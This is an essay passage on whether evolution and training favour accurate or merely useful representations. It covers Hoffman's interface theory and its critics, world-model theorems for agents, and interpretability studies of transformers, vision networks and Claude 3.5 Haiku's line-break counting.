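The main reason is that usefulness often does not rise and fall with the quantity an animal senses. Too little water kills, for example, and so does too much. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs one of Hoffman's models with bananas, whose colour runs from green (0) through yellow to black (1) and whose food value peaks in the middle. An agent has only four signals for all these colours and always takes the banana whose signal ranks highest. Its average payoff can reach only 0.48 if the signals must keep the order of the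 colours, but 0.67 if they need not. It gets the higher payoff by using the top signal for ripe bananas and the same lower signal for slightly green and slightly brown ones. Hoffman calls this an interface strategy, because the signal no longer shows which of two bananas is further along the colour scale.

The agent with ordered signals does badly largely because it must treat the highest colour as the best one, so it prefers black bananas to yellow. A shopper can see the colours in their right order and still prefer yellow. The model ties what a signal indicates to how much the agent wants it, which makes accuracy look worse than it is.

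### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, offer a general proof. An animal has a fixed set of possible percepts, and each state of the world produces them with certain probabilities. Each state also has a fitness payoff. The animal has several options in front of it, perceives each one, and picks. There are two ways to pick:

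- **Truth**: for each percept, work out the single most probable state of the world, look up that state's payoff, and take the option where it is highest.
- **Fitness-only**: for each percept, average the payoffs of all the states that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities, and take the option with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two percepts, A and B. The names of the foods are added here.

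| Food | How common | Chance of percept A | Chance of percept B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figs | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Berries | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Leaves | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, something that looks like A is figs, berries or leaves with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For B the probabilities are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The Truth strategy takes A to be berries, worth 4, and B to be leaves, worth 3, so it picks A. But the average payoffs are

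A: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5
B: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6

Fitness-only picks B, because B is more often figs. In a large population, animals that choose this way would drive the others to extinction.

The theorem concerns all possible payoff functions and all possible prior probabilities of the world's states. If |X| is the number of percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

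(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1).

The bound is a third for four percepts, 80 per cent for 11 and 98 per cent for 101. With three or fewer percepts it is zero or negative, so it implies nothing about the example above.

There are two problems with reading this as a proof that perception is false. The first is that both strategies receive the same percepts and use correct probabilities for figs, berries and leaves. Truth loses because it discards those probabilities and acts as though its best guess were certain. An animal with accurate beliefs about how likely each food is, and a sensible way of acting on them, would choose exactly as Fitness-only does. So the theorem shows that ignoring uncertainty is a disadvantage, which isn't a reason to think the winner misperceives anything.

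The other problem is that the proof derives its bound by counting how often the two strategies' choices would coincide if they were independent, which they aren't. If each percept came from exactly one state of the world, the best guess would always be right and the two strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. The bound can therefore hold only if percepts lump many states together.

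Prakash and colleagues would not be much troubled by the first point. They say they described both strategies in terms of probabilities about the world only so that the two could compete. They think perception instead works by inference within a space of representations that may share no structure with the world. The theorem does not establish this much stronger claim.

### Where do the payoffs come from?

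Hoffman's side has another argument that does concern structure. With ten levels of salt and ten possible payoffs, there are ten billion ways to assign a payoff to each level. Only 92,378 of these assignments never lower the payoff as the salt increases. So a payoff function picked at random will almost never keep the order of the levels, and the chance shrinks towards zero as the numbers of levels and payoffs grow. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* concludes that natural selection can't support accurate perception unless somebody finds strong, non-circular restrictions on payoffs.

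Payoffs in nature aren't random, though. Two pools with nearly the same salinity are about equally good for a frog's eggs. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that some restriction of this kind must hold for any sense worth having, since perceiving salinity would be pointless if payoffs jumped with every small change in it. This seems right, but it isn't enough to answer Hoffman, because the banana's food value also changes smoothly and the interface strategy still won.

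### One perceptual system, many goals

Berke and colleagues argue that Hoffman's models left out the fact that animals want more than one thing. In their example, a frog lays its eggs in brackish pools, and fresh water and very salty water are equally bad for this. A frog that perceived only "good" and "bad" would do well at laying eggs. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. It then has to tell fresh water from very salty water, but it perceives both as "bad".

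The frog could escape if its pools looked different whenever its goal changed. Berke and colleagues think human perception does not work like that. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we measure them, and an apple looks the same whether we want to throw it or eat it. The argument depends on this view of perception, which is controversial among psychologists.

They tested the idea by simulated evolution. Each of 1,000 agents saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. An agent counted as veridical if its colours respected the order of the quantities, for example red for one to five and green for the rest. In each of 1,500 generations, the agents made 100 choices, reproduced in proportion to their winnings, and passed on their colour schemes with occasional mutations. About 99 per cent of the agents started out non-veridical.

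Veridical schemes came to dominate in 8 per cent of simulations with a single payoff function, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of payoff functions mattered more than their number. With only two, veridical schemes dominated every time if the functions hardly overlapped, and in 91 per cent of simulations if they overlapped by half.

These agents' percepts are "veridical" only in a modest sense. An agent that can tell only "five or less" from "six or more" knows little about quantities, though it registers them in the right order. Given the current goal, each agent worked out which colour had the higher average payoff and took it, a rule that Prakash and colleagues call Fitness-only. The simulations do not contradict the theorem, because they are about which percepts are useful to have, while the theorem is about how to act on a percept.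 An animal can choose purely by fitness and still do best with percepts that correspond to the world.

Prakash and colleagues address changing goals by arguing that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so the comparison always comes out the same way. But this again compares two ways of choosing with one fixed set of percepts, and doesn't address whether a different set would have served all the goals better. Hoffman and Singh considered that question in 2012 and saw no principled reason why more goals should bring more truth, though they left it open until someone worked out the mathematics.

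Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, has since worked out a good deal of it. For two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, let

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average, over all tasks f, of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))².

If the frog lays eggs half the time and hunts larvae half the time, and salty and fresh pools differ by 0 for eggs and by 1 for larvae, then σ² is 0.5. Dalla Riva proves that when one fixed set of percepts must serve every task, the best set separates every pair of states for which σ² is above zero, provided there are enough percepts. If two pools differ only in a trace metal that affects neither eggs nor larvae, σ² is zero and merging them does no harm. When there are too few percepts, the best set gives priority to the distinctions that matter most often or matter most. Hoffman's result is the case with only one task.

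This looks to me like the right way to settle most of the dispute, but it doesn't give the realist everything.

As with sufficient statistics, the theorem determines which states an animal can tell apart, but not which percept stands for each state. Salt water could smell of roses, for example. An interface theorist can therefore accept the result and still deny that our percepts resemble anything. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, takes the sensible middle position that perception can be truthful about relations between things even if it is not truthful about the things themselves, and that evolution should favour this.

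Other replies reach a similar conclusion. Martínez points out that Hoffman's agents act on a single cue, whereas real animals combine several. A sense organ that lacks information about the other cues, or about which action would be best, can do no better than signal what is there and leave the decision to a later stage. The psychologist Barton Anderson observed in 2015 that an animal that perceives only that its water level is bad can't tell whether to drink or to stop drinking. Angelucci, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, finds that a partly accurate perceiver does better once the model allows the environment to change.

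### Does the argument saw off its own branch?

People learned about evolution by looking at finches, fossils and cells. If the things we see are almost certainly not there, it's hard to say why anyone should believe the evolutionary theory that Hoffman starts from. Bagwell (2023) makes this objection in *Debunking interface theory*, and argues that Hoffman can't answer it by appealing to Universal Darwinism, the abstract idea that anything that varies, gets selected and passes on its traits will evolve.

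Hoffman and his colleagues have several answers. They accept that biology is part of the interface, and write in a reply to critics, Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that neurons too are only icons. They respond to the worry that nobody could know the theory to be true by saying that no scientific theory can be proved true and that theirs makes testable predictions. The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* also states the theorem as a conditional: if perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that doesn't attempt such inference does better. On this reading, the argument assumes its starting point in order to refute it, and does not need it to be true. *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* (2024) addresses Bagwell's charge directly.

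The conditional form of the argument avoids plain self-contradiction. But it shows only that at least one premise must be rejected, not which one. The premise that payoffs are effectively random, or that an animal has only one goal, is much easier to give up than the premise that apples exist.

In a rejoinder that appeared in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman denies that percepts are accurate even about fitness, and says they are just good enough to beat the competition. This raises a further difficulty, because a percept that reliably guides a frog to pools where its eggs hatch carries information about those pools, whatever else it gets wrong.

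### MuZero: a model that only has to be useful

Engineers have built something close to Hoffman's animal. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and it plans with a model of the game it learned itself. One part of the network turns the observations so far into a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part turns any hidden state into a value (how well things are likely to go from here) and a policy (which moves look promising). MuZero plans by trying out sequences of moves on the hidden states.

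Training corrects only the predicted rewards, values and policies, so a hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board position. Two positions that look different could share one hidden state if the same moves were good in both and led to the same results.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in 2020, under the name value equivalence. Let v be any way of scoring states and π any policy. One step of planning computes

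T(s) = the average of r + γ v(s′),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state when the agent follows π from s, and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and scorings, if they give the same T for all of them.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner leaves the hall and ends up in the kitchen half the time and the study the other half. A model that predicts it will always reach the kitchen is false. But if the only goal is to get back to the charger, and both rooms are equally far from it, the false model predicts the robot's success as well as the true one does. The false model fails if the robot has to fetch a sock from the study. Grimm and colleagues proved that as one adds policies and ways of scoring outcomes, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect description of the environment is left.

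In 2021 Joery de Vries and colleagues compared the hidden states MuZero predicts for a series of moves with the ones it computes from the actual observations after those moves, and found that the two can diverge. *What model does MuZero learn?*, a 2023 paper by Jinke He and colleagues, reported that the model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it trained on, which limits how much planning with it can improve play. MuZero does well anyway, partly because its policy steers the search towards moves it already tends to make, where the model is more accurate.

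### Leaving out what can't be predicted

LeCun's JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) also discards detail on purpose, but its test is whether the detail can be predicted. One network encodes part of a video, another encodes a hidden part, and a predictor tries to predict the second code from the first. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual codes, so the model isn't penalised for failing to predict every leaf on a windy tree, and the encoder can drop the leaves. A code that never changed would be perfectly predictable, so designers add safeguards to stop the encoder from dropping everything.

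The results so far are encouraging. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested a video version of JEPA on pairs of clips, one possible and one physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one standard test, the model's prediction error correctly identified the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time, while networks that predict pixels were close to chance. Later that year Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. These networks seem to have kept more of what matters about objects by leaving out details such as leaves.

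However, the features that are easiest to predict may not be the important ones. Vlad Sobal and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network coped well with background noise that changed at every step, but failed when the noise stayed fixed. A fixed pattern is the easiest thing in the scene to predict, so the network can represent it instead of the moving object. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose, but here the training signal did not match that purpose.

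### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a certain kind of agent can't be good at everything without learning how the world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that an agent might not need to learn this, since it can always consult the world itself.

Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always tell which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and for every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.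 Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.045 of the truth.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot gets over a certain door sill nine times in ten. The experimenter tells it either to turn left now and then get over the sill at most k times in 20 attempts, or to turn right now and then get over it more than k times. The first turn shows which outcome the agent's policy favours. A good agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large. An excellent one switches at k = 18, which gives an estimated success rate of 18/20, or 0.9. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model without looking inside the agent.

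Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is good only at goals it can reach with its next action, its behaviour may contain no information about P. An imperfect agent can also do well without learning about rare events. The conditions seem stricter than necessary, though. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents failed some goals completely, but the recovered model was fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

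The proof shows that the agent's behaviour determines a model, but not that the agent plans with one or that any part of its activations is structured like one. In principle, the policy could be an enormous table with an entry for every situation and goal.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, explains why a real agent could not work from such a table. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are more possible pictures of that size than anyone could store or learn one by one. A system that assumed nothing about the world would have to treat each picture as a separate case. Networks need far fewer examples because their design suits the world's structure, and Poldrack concludes that anything intelligent must have internal states that reflect that structure. Goals make the table even larger, since their number grows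 doubly exponentially with depth. The argument is convincing against tables, but it requires only that a network exploit some of the world's regularities, as MuZero does.

### When more goals are not enough

So far the two sides seem compatible. A false but useful model can do best when there are few goals, while many different goals require a largely accurate one. But how success is measured matters a great deal.

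*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings, provided δ is below one half. Oddly, even if every state looks the same to the agent, success at enough goals still implies that its behaviour encodes the true probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reach one without its observations showing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the conclusion no longer follows, and an agent can perform perfectly without any information about the world behind its observations.

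If training penalises the robot in the mirror example for collisions, then over enough errands around the room it will penalise a floor plan that shows open floor where the wall is. If training measures only how well the robot predicts the next camera image, a plan with a second room behind the glass may do just as well as an accurate one, as long as the robot keeps its distance from the mirror. More prediction tasks of the same kind won't favour the accurate plan.

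Even goals about real states don't fully determine what an agent must learn about the world. Richens and colleagues give the example of two quantities that change together because one causes the other. An agent can reach every goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause, because the probabilities are the same either way. It needs to know this only if the environment itself changes, for instance if someone directly changes one of the quantities. The theorem also takes the list of states as given. Whoever writes the goals has already decided what counts as a different state of the world, and the resulting model uses those distinctions.

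## Where have trained networks been found to misrepresent the world?

A network trained on a narrow task could succeed at it while misrepresenting its surroundings, and researchers have looked for such networks. They usually observe wrong outputs first and then have to work out what went wrong inside the network. A robot that drives into a wall may have a false floor plan, or an accurate plan and a wrong estimate of its own position on it. Some known cases turn out not to be errors about the world.

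### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. Every sequence followed a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data did not include the map itself. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

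The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the turns they rated most likely were legal, meaning a street led that way. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new start and destination pairs. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a test of single moves is too easy. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and rates all seven columns equally at every turn will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Their stricter test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk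 network did so in half of the cases, the shortest-route network in 10 per cent and the third network in 5 per cent.

They also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their method used real streets for as long as these could account for the routes, and added false ones only when it had to. The random-walk network's map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that passed over others. In a final test they replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, as a closed road might, and counted the routes that were still valid:

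| Turns replaced at random | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues drew these maps from the networks' outputs. If the networks contain the same maps internally, they are simply wrong about Manhattan. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a much better map.

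For each intersection, the researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The network also uses these directions. In 200 tests, the researchers removed the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. The network then made the right final move from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they added a random intersection's direction.

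A network with a good map can still produce impossible streets if it mistakes where the taxi is, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to such errors. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions that lie mostly within a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network then favours turns that are legal at that other intersection. The true intersection's signal is weakest late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides were common in the map test, where destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training.

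The same explanation accounts for much of the result on the two-route test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test, and found that the activations encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the two-route score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

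The random-walk network sometimes misrepresents the world, mainly the taxi's position and much less the streets. Some of the failure remains unexplained, since the two-route score is still below a perfect 1. In one test of whether the network connects each intersection to the right next one, only 77 per cent of streets passed. The defence does not extend to the shortest-route network, in which only 12.7 per cent of intersections passed the test that 99.6 per cent passed in the random-walk network. The original verdict seems right for the shortest-route network. As with Othello-GPT, training on random sequences gave the better model, probably for the same reason.

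The random-walk network's internal map also differs from a street map in a way that helps the network. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions in the activations. This distorts the city's distances, but if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal, and it can often recover the true position from the previous few positions.

Researchers have since tried other ways of training on the same rides. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state, and reports better planning and more compact representations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks handle detours better if they learn to predict several turns at once, though the detours replaced only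 1 per cent of turns. However, representing the streets more accurately does not guarantee much better navigation. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, the one that had learned to predict its next state scored 95 per cent on a probe for streets, against 82 per cent for the other, but its success with detours was only one percentage point higher.

### Planetary orbits

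Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. The force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

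In a larger test, researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple predictor the true positions, velocities and masses, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

An orbit does not reveal a planet's mass, because a pebble and a planet that start in the same place at the same speed follow practically the same path around the sun. No network could therefore work out the size of the force from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the first test. In the larger test, they supplied two true values from every test orbit, so that only the distance was left to vary.

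Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the input. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Each token starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It had learned this only roughly, since the best linear readout of a coordinate from the tokens had an R² of 0.86 and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network could not measure the distance r accurately and had little chance of computing the gravitational force, which is proportional to 1/r².

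Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they received. The figures are the R² of linear probes:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
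| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given a long record of positions fits a curve to them and extends it, as Kepler might have done, while a network given only two positions represents the force. The networks given long records also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

An ellipse is a true description of an orbit, so a network that represents ellipses and not forces is not wrong about the planets, but it lacks something that a different task would need. Liu and colleagues' reply does not fully answer the first study, however, because they kept the strength of the sun's gravity constant, whereas the original solar systems had suns of different masses. They also relied on probes, which do not show that the network given two positions could adapt to predicting forces from a few examples.

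Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to retain the information needed to list the legal moves and to represent the rest less accurately. Their results also show that it had retained a good deal more than the legal moves required. After further training to report which colour had more discs, the transformer that had first learned Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not.

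They also gave three general-purpose models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the rest without a hint that the numbers were forces, and mostly did badly. This is weak evidence about what the models represent, because Newton's law was certainly in their training text and they may only have failed to recognise that it applied. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 older and newer models that take both images and text. These models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian physics.

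### Letters and tokens

Some errors begin before the network's first layer. A language model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, each identified by a vocabulary number that doesn't show how the token is spelled. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

Tokenisation preserves spelling, because anyone who has the vocabulary can turn tokens back into letters. But the network does not have the vocabulary, so it has to learn the spelling of each token from indirect evidence.

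Networks learn a surprising amount about spelling this way. In 2022 Itay Itzhak and Omer Levy trained a small network to spell out tokens from the lists of numbers that the language model RoBERTa uses to represent them, and it spelled up to a third of the vocabulary correctly. In the same year Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald found that probes could detect from such lists whether a token contained a given letter, and that this generally worked better in larger models. They suggested that networks pick up this knowledge partly because letters correlate with grammar, as in the many English adverbs that end in "ly", and partly because the same word can be split into different tokens, for example after a typing error, so that its parts appear in similar contexts to the whole.

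A model can also avoid the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, so that each letter has its own token and the model can count them. This changes the input X instead of the internal state Z, much as a person might count on paper. A model that miscounts without this step lacks information the task needs because of how the engineers encoded the text.

### Counting characters in a line

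Emails, computer code and scanned books often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model needs the current line's length, the maximum length and the next word's length, all in characters. The input tokens don't give these lengths directly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company Anthropic, predicts these breaks. In one of their examples the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. After a space, "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not, and the model breaks the line only before "aluminum".

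Attention modules in the first two layers estimate the length of the current line. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters per token, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. The activations represent the result as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions. Later attention modules estimate the space left by comparing this position with a similar representation of the line width, and the model then compares that space with the length of the next word.

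The researchers tested this account by replacing the activations for one count with those for another, which changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied the same task and found that removing the three main directions that carry the count at one layer sharply increased errors. The model has thus recovered a fact about the page that is not explicit in its input, which makes this one of the clearest cases of access to something beyond the tokens.

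The mechanism a model uses to predict line breaks can also fail. In files that record changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a sensible place to start counting. Some of the attention modules that normally look back to the last line break also respond to "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the string into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the break correctly. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. The probability of a line break started at 0.79, and most pairs reduced it only moderately. A few disrupted it badly, and nearly all of these were related to code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the last line break tended to affect the prediction more.

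The paper compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, but does not claim that the two have the same cause. Both may occur because a cue that is informative in its usual setting leads to a mistake outside it. While the illusion lasts, the count does not match the text.

### Compressed number scales

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that together track line length, each active over its own range. The ranges widen as lines get longer, so the model represents the length of long lines less precisely than that of short ones. Animals and people represent quantities in a similar way, and find it much easier to tell 5 dots from 6 than 105 from 106. Earlier studies had found a similar pattern in how language models represent numbers.

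A simple model of such a scale is z = log n. A small change in n then changes z by

dz = dn / n,

so a fixed amount of noise in z produces an error in n that grows in proportion to n. Whether this is a distortion depends on which errors matter, as it does in Shannon's rate-distortion theory. A caterer who is ten meals short has a crisis at a dinner for 20 and hardly a problem at one for 2,000. If errors matter in proportion to the total, a compressed scale puts precision where it is most useful. Line breaks are different, because three characters too many will overrun a long line just as they will a short one. Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless predicts the breaks well at every width up to 150 characters, and one reason may be that several attention modules with different offsets combine to estimate the remaining space.

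### Strong and weak features

A network may represent everything its task needs but devote far more of its activity to some features than to others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two facts about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly for new lists. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy fact explained over half of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

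A small example shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Let a and b each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activations be

z = (3a, b).

The first number, a, has a variance of 9 and the second, b, has a variance of 1, so a explains 90 per cent of the total variance and b explains 10 per cent. The next layer can still recover both without error. The difference matters if something disturbs the activations, because reversing b takes a change of 2, compared with 6 for a. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that a much smaller push reversed their network's answer to the hard question.

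The gap arises partly because networks learn simple features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard fact before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute a hard fact in several ways, and a network that mixes them spreads the relevant activity over more dimensions. Features that are rare in the training data also take up less of the representation, even when the network has learned them equally well. The image networks in the study did not all favour easy features. Plain convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers, favoured shape, the hardest.

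This does not seem to be a distortion. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that it is not even a bias, since it reflects real differences between the computations. They are mainly concerned that it misleads researchers who take a feature's share of the variance as a sign of its importance. The problem does seem to lie in how researchers read the variance, because the network gets nothing wrong about its input and leaves out nothing that it needs. Its strong response to one fact would misrepresent the lists only if the strength of a response stood for importance, and nothing in the network uses strength that way.

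### Texture and shape

In a better-known case of uneven emphasis, image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard ResNet chose it only 22 per cent of the time. In ordinary photographs an elephant's skin comes with an elephant's shape, so a network that relies on texture is seldom wrong until it sees a picture in which the two don't match.

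The bias depended on training. After Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on pictures with randomly altered textures, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87 per cent for a very large vision transformer. Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the original diagnosis in 2025. A picture with conflicting cues forces a choice but does not measure how much a network needs each cue, so they removed shape, texture and colour in turn. They found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. The claim that image networks in general perceive textures where people perceive objects is therefore out of date.

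### Patterns that people cannot see

So far, people have known the right answer and could check the network against it. Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 work on adversarial examples makes it harder to assume that people are always the better judges. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst possible change δ to each picture, within a limit too small for people to notice:

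the average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

The main evidence for such features comes from networks trained only on manipulated images. For example, a picture of a dog was altered imperceptibly until another network classified it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". In one version of the experiment, the new label always depended on the true one, so relying on what people could see in the pictures would lead to wrong answers on ordinary photographs. A network trained on these pictures still classified 44 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

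On this account, the network that classifies an altered image of a panda as a gibbon has correctly detected a real sign of gibbons, which someone added to the image. Its mistake is like that of a customs officer who accepts a perfect forgery despite having good eyesight.

Later results limit this defence. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features from ordinary classifiers were of little use to networks that had learned in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. This suggests that many of these features are shortcuts for one kind of task and not general properties of cats. Overlap between features may be another cause of adversarial examples. Beckmann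 and colleagues cite work showing that attacks can exploit this overlap, which also produced the illegal turns in their taxi network. Such an attack would exploit a flaw in how the network stores information, so the image would not need to contain any sign of a gibbon.

People may also perceive these patterns to some extent. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture contained a cat. People and networks therefore differ partly in how strongly these patterns affect them.

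### Different inputs that a network treats as the same

A network can also miss differences that are obvious to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with model metamers. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same, such as pure yellow light and the mixture of red and green that a screen uses to imitate it. To make model metamers, the researchers adjusted noise until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture or a recorded word. Metamers from early layers resembled the original. Many from late layers were unrecognisable to people, although the network gave them the same label as the original.

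A classifier has to give some different inputs the same label, since every photograph of a dog should be labeled "dog". The problem is that it also gives that label to some images that nobody would say show a dog. Those labels are false if they are claims about what is in the picture.

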